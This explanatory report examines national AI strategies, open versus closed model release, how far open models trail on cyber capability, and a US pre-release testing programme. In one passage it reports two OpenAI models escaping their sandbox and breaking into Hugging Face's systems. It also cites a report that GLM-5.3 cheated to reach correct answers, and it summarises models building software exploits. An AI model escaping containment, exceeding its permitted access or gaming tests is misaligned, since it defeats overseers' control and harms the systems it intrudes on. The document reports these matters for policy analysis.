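# Coordinating national strategies for advanced AI across open and closed developers

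## What a national AI strategy tries to coordinate

A national AI strategy is the collection of laws, export rules, subsidies, contracts and tests through which a government tries to influence who builds advanced artificial intelligence, who may use it and for what. The systems involved are general-purpose models, which can write text and software, analyse images or carry out long tasks on a computer. Private companies build most of them. Some publish their models for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access. The same rule can restrict one company heavily and another very little, and the developers a government most wants to influence may be in another country.

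### Weights, compute and access

A developer trains a model with software that works through an enormous body of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its predictions. The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. They can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as legal documents or conversations in a minority language.

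Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Regulators use it to estimate how capable, and so how dangerous, a model is likely to be. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that its advantage is that a regulator can know the figure before training starts. It is still a crude measure, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations.

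Most people who use a model never handle its weights. They use a website or an app, or their own software sends requests through an API, a connection to a model that someone else runs. Outsiders can reach a closed model only in these ways, because the developer keeps the weights. A current example is Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released in November 2026. Customers use it through Anthropic's own service or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Access to some closed models is more restricted. Anthropic offers a companion model, Mythos 5.2, only to verified organisations in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

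An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for download, usually without the training data or the full training code. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a current example, but Z.ai released it in stages. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai staff wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, vetted security partners examined the model first, broader access and an API followed, and the weights came last. GLM-5.3 was in effect a closed model until Z.ai published the weights. A developer can open a closed model at any time, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied.

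The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Its counterpart for AI, *The Open Source AI Definition*, requires developers to provide a model's weights, along with the code and information about the training data used to derive them, so that others can study how the model was made. People often use "open source" more loosely, for any downloadable model. K2 Horizon, a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, aims for the fuller kind of openness. MBZUAI (2026) announced all six in September as fully open, with weights, code, data and methods, but the download page for the largest, Hugging Face's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, listed the data and training code as still to come.

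### Four aims, and what open release does to them

Most national strategies combine four aims. Governments want a lead over rival countries. They want security, meaning that dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, are kept away from people who would use them. They want wide adoption, so that businesses and public services benefit from AI. And they want independence from foreign suppliers, often called AI sovereignty, which is the ability to run and govern the AI a country relies on without permission from another state or company.

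A country can lead in AI by having the best model or by having the model that everyone else builds on, and open release helps with the second. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that people everywhere will adopt the best models they can get, so American companies that publish models as good as China's will find users around the world. A country that publishes its best model may gain influence over what others build, but it also gives rivals the model and so may lose some of its technical advantage. The American company Meta forbade military use in the licence for its open-weight Llama models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used Llama for military purposes anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) takes the episode as a sign of how little a licence can enforce once the weights are released.

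Open weights harm security because anyone who holds them can undo the training that makes a model refuse to write malware. Toh and Jain, reviewing experiments on older open models, put the cost at a few hundred dollars of computing. Yet open weights have also helped defenders. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models. Hugging Face's investigators first used Claude models, but the models' safeguards did not distinguish analyzing an exploit from launching one and blocked much of the work. GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, then helped the investigators reconstruct the intrusion. The case shows that they needed a capable model with fewer restrictions, which is a narrower point than the one Brookings uses it to support, that open models are not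 inherently less secure. A closed developer can also supply such a model to people it has checked, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

Adoption probably gains the most from open weights, because any company with servers can offer the model to customers, and competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains the popularity of Chinese models largely this way. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reported that American companies' AI bills have multiplied, and that many have turned to Chinese open weights because they are cheaper. This is a mixed result for Washington, since it spreads both AI and a rival's technology through the American economy. Open models are also harder to maintain. The developer of a closed model can repair a flaw for every customer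 at once, but each user of an open model has to install the repair, and Tse and colleagues see no guarantee that they will.

The argument about independence became much more concrete on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company complied by switching both models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, said the pause had affected customers in Britain as well as the United States and had raised the issue of technological sovereignty, the Estonian site am.ee reported in *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Fable 5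 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Newsroom*. Customers can also lose access when a developer retires a closed model for ordinary business reasons, and every application built on it then has to migrate or break. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* lists this risk among the reasons for running open weights instead.

A country with its own copy of an open-weight model can keep running it whatever happens abroad, but this independence lasts only as long as the model stays good enough, because the developer can withhold the next version. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on the weights of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Japanese company Rakuten built its largest model on weights from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives both examples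 and warns that whoever spreads a resource can also ration it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* argues that a developer that publishes weights but keeps its data and computing to itself gives others a model without the capacity to produce one.

### Where a state can act

A government can intervene at six points in the life of a model. The table shows what it can do at each point and how that changes when a developer publishes the weights.

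| Point | What a state can do | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing | Restrict who may buy advanced chips or rent data-centre capacity | Weaker: large models still need much hardware, small ones do not |
| Training | Set duties on data, security and risk assessment | Gone for this model, intact for the next |
| Release | Require tests, delay publication or forbid it | Gone for this model |
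| Use | Make the developer monitor, restrict or cut off customers; regulate users and hosts | Control through the developer is gone; law on users and hosts remains |
| Purchasing | Choose which models public bodies buy, and on what terms | Intact |
| Funding | Pay for computing, research or whole models | Intact |

The most important loss is control through the developer. A company that hosts its own model can monitor how customers use it, slow them down, investigate abuse, revoke accounts, update safeguards or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain list these powers and observe that the developer loses all of them over any copy that is downloaded. The American order of June 2026 took effect at once because a single company controlled access, and no one in Beijing or anywhere else has that control over GLM-5.3.

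A regulator also has no single obvious place to look for the copies. People often modify and redistribute open models many times across several jurisdictions, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), so the person who removed a model's safeguards may be subject to different laws from both the original developer and the eventual user. Websites that host models can delete them. This is a real obstacle for casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but determined users can find a copy elsewhere.

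Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models still takes substantial computing and expertise, so controls on chips and data centres retain some effect even after a model is published. That effect is weakening as personal computers become able to run larger models. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes laptops, due on sale in autumn 2026, that can run fairly large models without an outside server.

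The period before publication therefore matters far more for an open model than for a closed one. Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data, and nobody can switch back on a capability the model never acquired. Filtering is only a partial defence, though, because a user can still give the model the missing documents. Tse and colleagues also conclude that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because no later control will catch what the tests missed. One reason to take this conclusion seriously is that Z.ai helped write it, even though it is inconvenient for a company whose business includes publishing open weights.

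### What makes a strategy coherent

A national strategy is coherent when its measures both have compatible aims and reach the developers they need to reach.

Measures are compatible if none undoes another, even if some aims are not fully met. Suppose a government subsidises open models so that the rest of the world will build on them, and also restricts foreign access to equally capable closed models to keep them from a rival. The rival can download the subsidised model, so the restriction achieves nothing. The government could avoid this by publishing only models below some level of danger, but those models must still be capable enough that people want them. The Manhattan Institute, which favours regular American releases subject to independent risk evaluations, believes that some models can meet both conditions but acknowledges that the range may be narrow.

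A measure's reach is the set of people and companies that have to obey it, and how far it needs to reach depends on its purpose. A safety test that binds only domestic developers adds little security if people can download an equally capable foreign model for free. But a rule about what government offices may buy needs to bind only the companies that want to sell to them, so it can work even if every foreign developer ignores it.

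Private ownership makes both conditions harder to meet. In its AI Action Plan, the White House saw "geostrategic value" in open models but described the choice between open and closed release as "fundamentally up to the developer", according to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025). A government that takes this position has an aim but no direct way to achieve it. It can make openness cheaper or more attractive, but companies choose for their own commercial reasons and disagree about what is safe. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. If both models are equally capable, the stricter company's caution doesn't protect the public, because the public's exposure depends on the least careful developer able to build such a model.

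Cross-border research makes it hard to say which country a model belongs to. The institute behind K2 Horizon works in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. The American chip company Nvidia trained its open model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni partly on text and image descriptions generated by Chinese models, including Qwen and models from DeepSeek, as The Decoder reported in *With Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, Nvidia reveals what really goes into a modern multimodal model*. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and American companies have accused Chinese ones of doing it on a large scale. The GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used in its investigation was a compressed version that Nvidia had made from Z.ai's weights. Officials could not enforce a ban on "Chinese models" without first knowing whether it covered that version and Rakuten's model.

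## Why some developers release their models and others do not

The companies with the strongest models keep them closed, and most of the companies trying to catch up publish theirs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models but do not let anyone download them. The Chinese start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of their flagship models. What a company sells is usually a better guide than its nationality to whether it publishes. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*), while the American companies Amazon and Nvidia publish weights. The table shows the position in December 2026.

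| Developer | What it releases | What it mainly sells |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Flagship GPT models closed; published gpt-oss in August 2025 | Subscriptions and API access |
| Anthropic | All Claude models closed, some limited to vetted customers | API access and subscriptions |
| Google | Gemini closed; publishes the smaller Gemma models | Advertising, cloud services |
| Meta | Muse Spark closed at first; now also Muse Spark Open | Advertising |
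| Amazon | Publishes Ergo | Cloud services, including other companies' closed models |
| Nvidia | Publishes Nemotron | Chips |
| Mistral (France) | Publishes weights | Hosted access and services for businesses |
| DeepSeek | Publishes its flagships | API access |
| Alibaba | Publishes most Qwen models; has kept some of the largest closed | Online retail, cloud services |
| Moonshot | Publishes its Kimi flagships | API access, a share of hosts' revenue |
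| Z.ai | Publishes its GLM flagships, GLM-5.3 after a delay | API access |
| ByteDance | Doubao closed | Advertising, apps |

Developers who release their models set different terms for their use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, lists gpt-oss and GLM-5 as unrestricted, but Gemma 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as open weights with restricted use.

### Downloads and revenue

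A developer that keeps its model's weights private is the only supplier, or chooses the few cloud companies that resell the model, so it can charge far more than the cost of computing. If it publishes the weights, it loses most of that margin to competing hosts.

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of models, provides some evidence of the difference. In August 2026 eight of the ten most-used models there were open, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. But closed developers took 96% of the money spent on models there between May and September 2025, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. The two figures are about a year apart, so open models may have a larger share of the revenue by now. On the other hand, OpenRouter's figures exclude what customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

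Open models, and Chinese ones in particular, look much stronger when measured by downloads. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time in 2025. On Hugging Face, users have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen, more than of any other family. These figures are good evidence of which models developers like to build on, but they don't reliably measure use. They exclude the most popular closed models, such as Claude and Gemini, because nobody can download them. A test system that fetches the same file every time it restarts can add thousands of downloads, while a bank that fetches it once and serves its whole staff for a year adds one. People who use an open model through a host's API add no downloads.

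Weak revenue also makes it harder to pay for the next model. Some open developers have struggled to raise capital because investors doubt the economics of giving weights away, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

Closed developers also give safety reasons. Anthropic did not put its Claude Mythos Preview model on general sale in April 2026. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that one of its main motives was the model's skill at turning software flaws into complete attacks. This decision is better evidence of a safety motive than keeping weights private, because Anthropic lost customers as a result. A company that depends on API sales has a business reason to keep weights private whether or not the model is dangerous.

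### What publishing brings in

Z.ai, then known mainly as Zhipu, sold a closed flagship in 2024. It changed course after DeepSeek became famous around the world for its R1 model, published in January 2025. In an interview that Cheung and Wang quote, Li Zixuan, who directs product strategy at the company, said Zhipu's leaders saw they could win attention by publishing weights and still earn money from an API. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," he said. He added that American customers "just don't accept your API" if you are a Chinese company, so a closed Zhipu could not have entered that market. Customers who run the weights on their own servers do not have to send data to China.

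Computing power is the other constraint. A company uses the same kinds of chips to serve customers as to train models, and Chinese companies are short of them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that this shortage makes it hard to meet users' demand while training the next model. If a start-up publishes its weights, companies elsewhere can host the model on their own chips. The start-up loses most of the income from the users they serve, but it lacked the chips to serve many of them anyway. Webster adds that the attention from releasing a model helps start-ups find investors and talent, which partly offsets the doubts that Hedlin describes.

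Other companies can afford to give models away because they sell something people need alongside them. Nvidia benefits when more organisations run their own models, since most of them will need chips. Chinese chipmakers have a similar interest, because they can tune their hardware and software directly to a model once its weights are public. The benefit is less clear for cloud companies. A popular open model can bring customers to Alibaba's or Amazon's data centres, but those customers can also take it to a competitor. Webster thinks this is why Alibaba has been more tempted than the start-ups to keep its best models closed, since it has the infrastructure to serve users itself and customers who come for the model may buy other services.

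Moonshot publishes its weights but seeks a share of revenue from outside companies that host its models, to keep some of the income it would otherwise lose. Alibaba has followed. In effect, this makes the host a distributor instead of a competitor. It is unclear how much money the arrangement will bring in. A developer has to find the hosts and, if they refuse to pay, enforce the terms in their countries, and a company that runs the model only for its own staff has no hosting revenue to share. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) judged the long-term viability of Chinese developers' commercial strategies uncertain, and it remains so.

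### Companies that changed course

Baidu, the Chinese search company, moved in the same direction as Zhipu, from a closed strategy to publishing some of its flagship models. Alibaba has gone back and forth. In 2025 it kept Qwen 3 Max closed but published most of the family. In January 2026 Chinese media reported a dispute between Alibaba's technical team, which wanted to release weights in full, and managers, who gave higher priority to API revenue. Cheung and Wang say the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business.

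The managers seem to have got their way next, since Alibaba offered the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only through its API. The timing was poor, because customers could download a model about as good. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with open weights on the same day in April as the preview of Alibaba's model. Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and the Qwen preview scored about 150, a difference well within the margin of error. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing its largest models, this time asking hosts for a share of their revenue.

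OpenAI gave away much less when it published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5. Epoch AI's index puts gpt-oss at about 141 and GPT-5 at 150. The open model was roughly level with o3-mini, which OpenAI had released that January, and somewhat below the best Qwen model already available to download. OpenAI could therefore serve developers who wanted weights without giving them a substitute for its main product.

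Meta's case is similar, though it took longer. The company had published its Llama models for years, but it kept the weights of Muse Spark private when it launched the model in April 2026. Muse Spark then scored 155, only two or three points below the best closed models and ahead of every open model. Meta later published a version called Muse Spark Open. The Indian Express connects that release to China's growing strength in open models. Meta called it the most capable open-weight model from the United States. By then, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 all scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, and Amazon's Ergo has since become the leading American open model.

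OpenAI and Meta both released models openly once they had little left to protect, while Z.ai and Moonshot release their best models because they are still trying to win users. If this explanation is right, a Chinese start-up that took the lead would have a strong reason to stop releasing its models, even if the Chinese government wanted it to continue. This is still untested because no open developer has held the lead.

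### How far open models trail closed ones

The size of the lag between open and closed models affects both business and security, because it determines how much extra a closed developer can charge and how long a capability that one company withholds stays unavailable to everyone else.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates models for the British government, has made the most detailed public estimate of how far open models lag behind the frontier in cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts leading open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a website, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months.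 AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks. The main one, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

The range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at cyberattacks even when new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had few networks to test on, none with defenders who responded to the attack. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so their true ability is probably a little higher.

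Lower prices narrow the gap further. AISI estimated that a long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford one attempt with the best model could make about 70 with DeepSeek's. Repeated attempts help with tasks that a model occasionally completes, but not with those that require a skill it lacks entirely.

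AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. Results from 23 July suggested that they were still some way from doing so. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not take control of the target, the hardest stage, for any of the 41 flaws in a test called ExploitBench. The leading American models did so for 20 on average.

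Three weeks later Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench and found that it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in open-weight models being seen as dangerous, but the security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, on 13 attack scenarios, and called the result the strongest it had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model completed three of the scenarios at least once and refused none.

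Z.ai did not train a new base model for GLM-5.3. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from its main body of text, and reports that cyber skill grew faster than the company expected. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out only weeks apart, but Kimi K3 never took control of the target in ExploitBench, while GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on that benchmark.

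A newer measurement puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in overall cyber capability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October, Lee and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI compared models on a version of the group's index made up of cybersecurity tests. The open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

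This does not show that the gap had widened since July, because it was measured differently in each case. AISI counted from the release of the closed model to the release of the open one, while Lee and Barry counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. GLM-5.3 was about four to six months behind by AISI's method, counting to the planned publication of its weights at the end of August. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated the gap at 5.7 months in April using another method, based on how long the tasks would take human experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

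The gap is smaller in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, estimated 4.4 months in September, using data on the length of task that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, from 3 December. It counts the days between the release of each open model's weights and the earlier release of the first closed model with at least the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November, and Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December, but only because a month had passed.

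All these comparisons have two weaknesses. First, developers may have had stronger models in private long before they sold them, as Raschka notes, so the real distance between laboratories could be larger. Second, the best open models are too big for most people to run, so for a small company that wants to run everything itself, open models are much further behind than four months. Mozilla's suggested setup for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server was ten points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 points below.

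### How long defenders have

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Suppose a closed developer builds a model very good at finding flaws in software, and lets only trusted defenders use it. If anyone can download an equally capable model L months later, the defenders have at most L months to find the flaws, write fixes and get users to install them. They will often have less, because access takes time to arrange and another company may start selling a similar closed model sooner.

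In an invented but plausible example, defenders get access on day 15 and find a serious flaw on day 45. The software's maintainers take 60 days to write and test a repair, finishing on day 105. If L is four months (about 120 days), users have 15 days to install the repair before attackers have the model. If L is seven months, they have 105 days. Installation is usually the step that defenders control least, and users have seven times as long for it at the top of AISI's range as at the bottom.

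The real case began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, its effort to use the model to secure critical software (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic expected many other companies to reach a similar level within six to twelve months (SC Media, *More Mythos-like models are coming*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a closed model, passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench after about three months. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). On that timetable, L was about 143 days, or a little under five months. That figure applies to one skill in one piece of software. GLM-5.3 is still five points behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's broader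 cyber index, so the window may have been longer for other kinds of attack.

Five months is a short time to clear the backlog of old flaws. Before launching GLM-5.3, Z.ai and Chinese security teams used its systems to look for flaws in 269 open-source projects and found 2,436. At launch, 53 of these were public, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The number is low partly because researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the maintainers have repaired it. But many of the flaws probably still needed repair at that point, about two weeks before the weights' release.

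L gives no protection against flaws found later, and repairing them can help attackers. In an open-source project, the corrected code often becomes public before users receive the update, and attackers can compare it with the old code to find the flaw. This used to be slow work. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or longer to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* reported that Mythos Preview produced a working attack on Firefox within an hour of a repair's publication, 18 days before the repaired version reached users.

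Open models can now also turn public software fixes into working attacks. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 the public changes to Firefox's code. The model built working attacks on six successive releases for roughly $1,000 each, and opening a web page was enough to let an attacker read files on the victim's computer. Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours to build, according to the Russian-language report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Mozilla has moved its minor Firefox updates from monthly to weekly, but if a fix becomes public just after one update, users can still be exposed for five days or more once an attack is ready. The researchers spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed.

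These costs weaken one common reassurance about open weights. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing changes little, because few people have the computing power to use the largest models at a dangerous scale. Webster similarly argues that the threat depends on an attacker's expertise and resources as well as on the model. Both points hold for an attacker who wants to search thousands of programs for unknown flaws, but they apply much less to one who uses known flaws. In another of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into an attack on Chrome with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of running time and $20.40 of computing.

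## Voluntary government testing before release in the United States

The American government tests new models before their developers release them, to make use of the months before a dangerous capability spreads. President Trump ordered the current programme on 2 June 2026, and officials presented the details to the large AI companies in August. Participation is voluntary, the main test concerns cyberattacks, and open-weight models are exempt.

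### What Mythos changed

CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation body, was testing models before the order. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by early May, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so evaluators could measure the models' underlying ability.

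Anthropic's decision in April to keep Mythos Preview off general sale made government testing before release urgent. Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, describes alarm among governments, banks and utility companies. The White House began to consider a formal review of new models, a departure from its light-touch approach. Officials had already been discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used in government, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

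Mythos probably had more effect on who would do the testing, because a model whose main danger was hacking strengthened the spy agencies' claim to the role. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed in May about who should evaluate models, and the draft plans suggested that the administration preferred the spy agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

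Some researchers doubted that Mythos was so exceptional. Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* cites work by the security company AISLE, which found that open models could detect many of the same flaws as Mythos. But detecting a flaw is easier than turning it into a working attack, and in July Mythos was still well ahead of open models at building attacks.

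### The order of 2 June

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting other officials, such as the National Cyber Director. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role in designing the programme.

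Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute pointed out, in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), that a developer who declines to join the programme can still have its model labelled as covered. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn that its model is covered. In practice the NSA can hardly measure an unreleased model without the developer's help, so an unwanted label is more likely after release, when it is too late for a pre-release review.

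A developer that takes part gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The public may not get the model until much later. If a company plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 March and put it on sale on 1 May, the government's access could begin on 30 January. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, but Trump put off signing it because he worried about slowing American companies, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The final order has no minimum period, no penalty for refusing and no procedure for a model that proves dangerous.

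The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to let defenders of critical infrastructure use a powerful model before attackers have anything similar, much as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might receive covered models. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. The choice also matters commercially, because a bank with early access can repair its systems while its competitors wait.

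Nothing in the order's testing section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. But the section doesn't ban such requirements either, and it leaves the government's powers under other laws unchanged. In June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to bring about the suspension of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they returned, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. A developer deciding whether to volunteer for testing has to take that episode into account.

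The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, checks the findings and helps distribute repairs. This works regardless of which model an attacker uses. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle and said it had begun receiving reports, but gave no figures for flaws repaired. Providers of open-source software also take part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

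Gold Eagle can help only if companies are willing to report their weaknesses. American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub* describes a conflict between Gold Eagle's job of sharing findings across government and the Treasury's promise to keep banks' scan results from regulators. A bank that fears an investigation has a reason to fix a flaw without telling anyone, even if other banks run the same software.

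### The August framework

The order left the practical arrangements to a framework that officials would design with developers. An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, White House staff went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

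The White House does not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies had commented on a draft, but officials did not let anyone at the meeting scan or photograph the final document, so participants have relied largely on memory. Most of what the public knows about it therefore comes from anonymous accounts.

Those accounts agree that open-weight models are exempt. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Bloomberg's sources described the same exemption in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, and so did three people who spoke to POLITICO for *White House AI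 vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption does not come from the order, which bases coverage on cyber capability and does not mention how a developer releases its model.

The rest of the definition is vague. Axios' sources said that the framework does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. It does contain some practical rules for the review:

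- Companies should submit models that are close to release, not early versions.
- The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.
- Employees have limited access during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge.

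Nobody outside the process knows the thresholds, the list of trusted partners or whether allied governments can be on it. Groups with quite different views of regulation have objected to this secrecy. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, and other groups asked Trump to publish the framework. The free-market Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders could not learn the criteria or the reasoning behind a decision. There is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train models to do well or badly on them, but it does not apply to the rules on who gets early access.

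The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for funding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners. This would take extra time and resources, but it would let another organisation check the result while keeping the classified material secret.

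### Use since September

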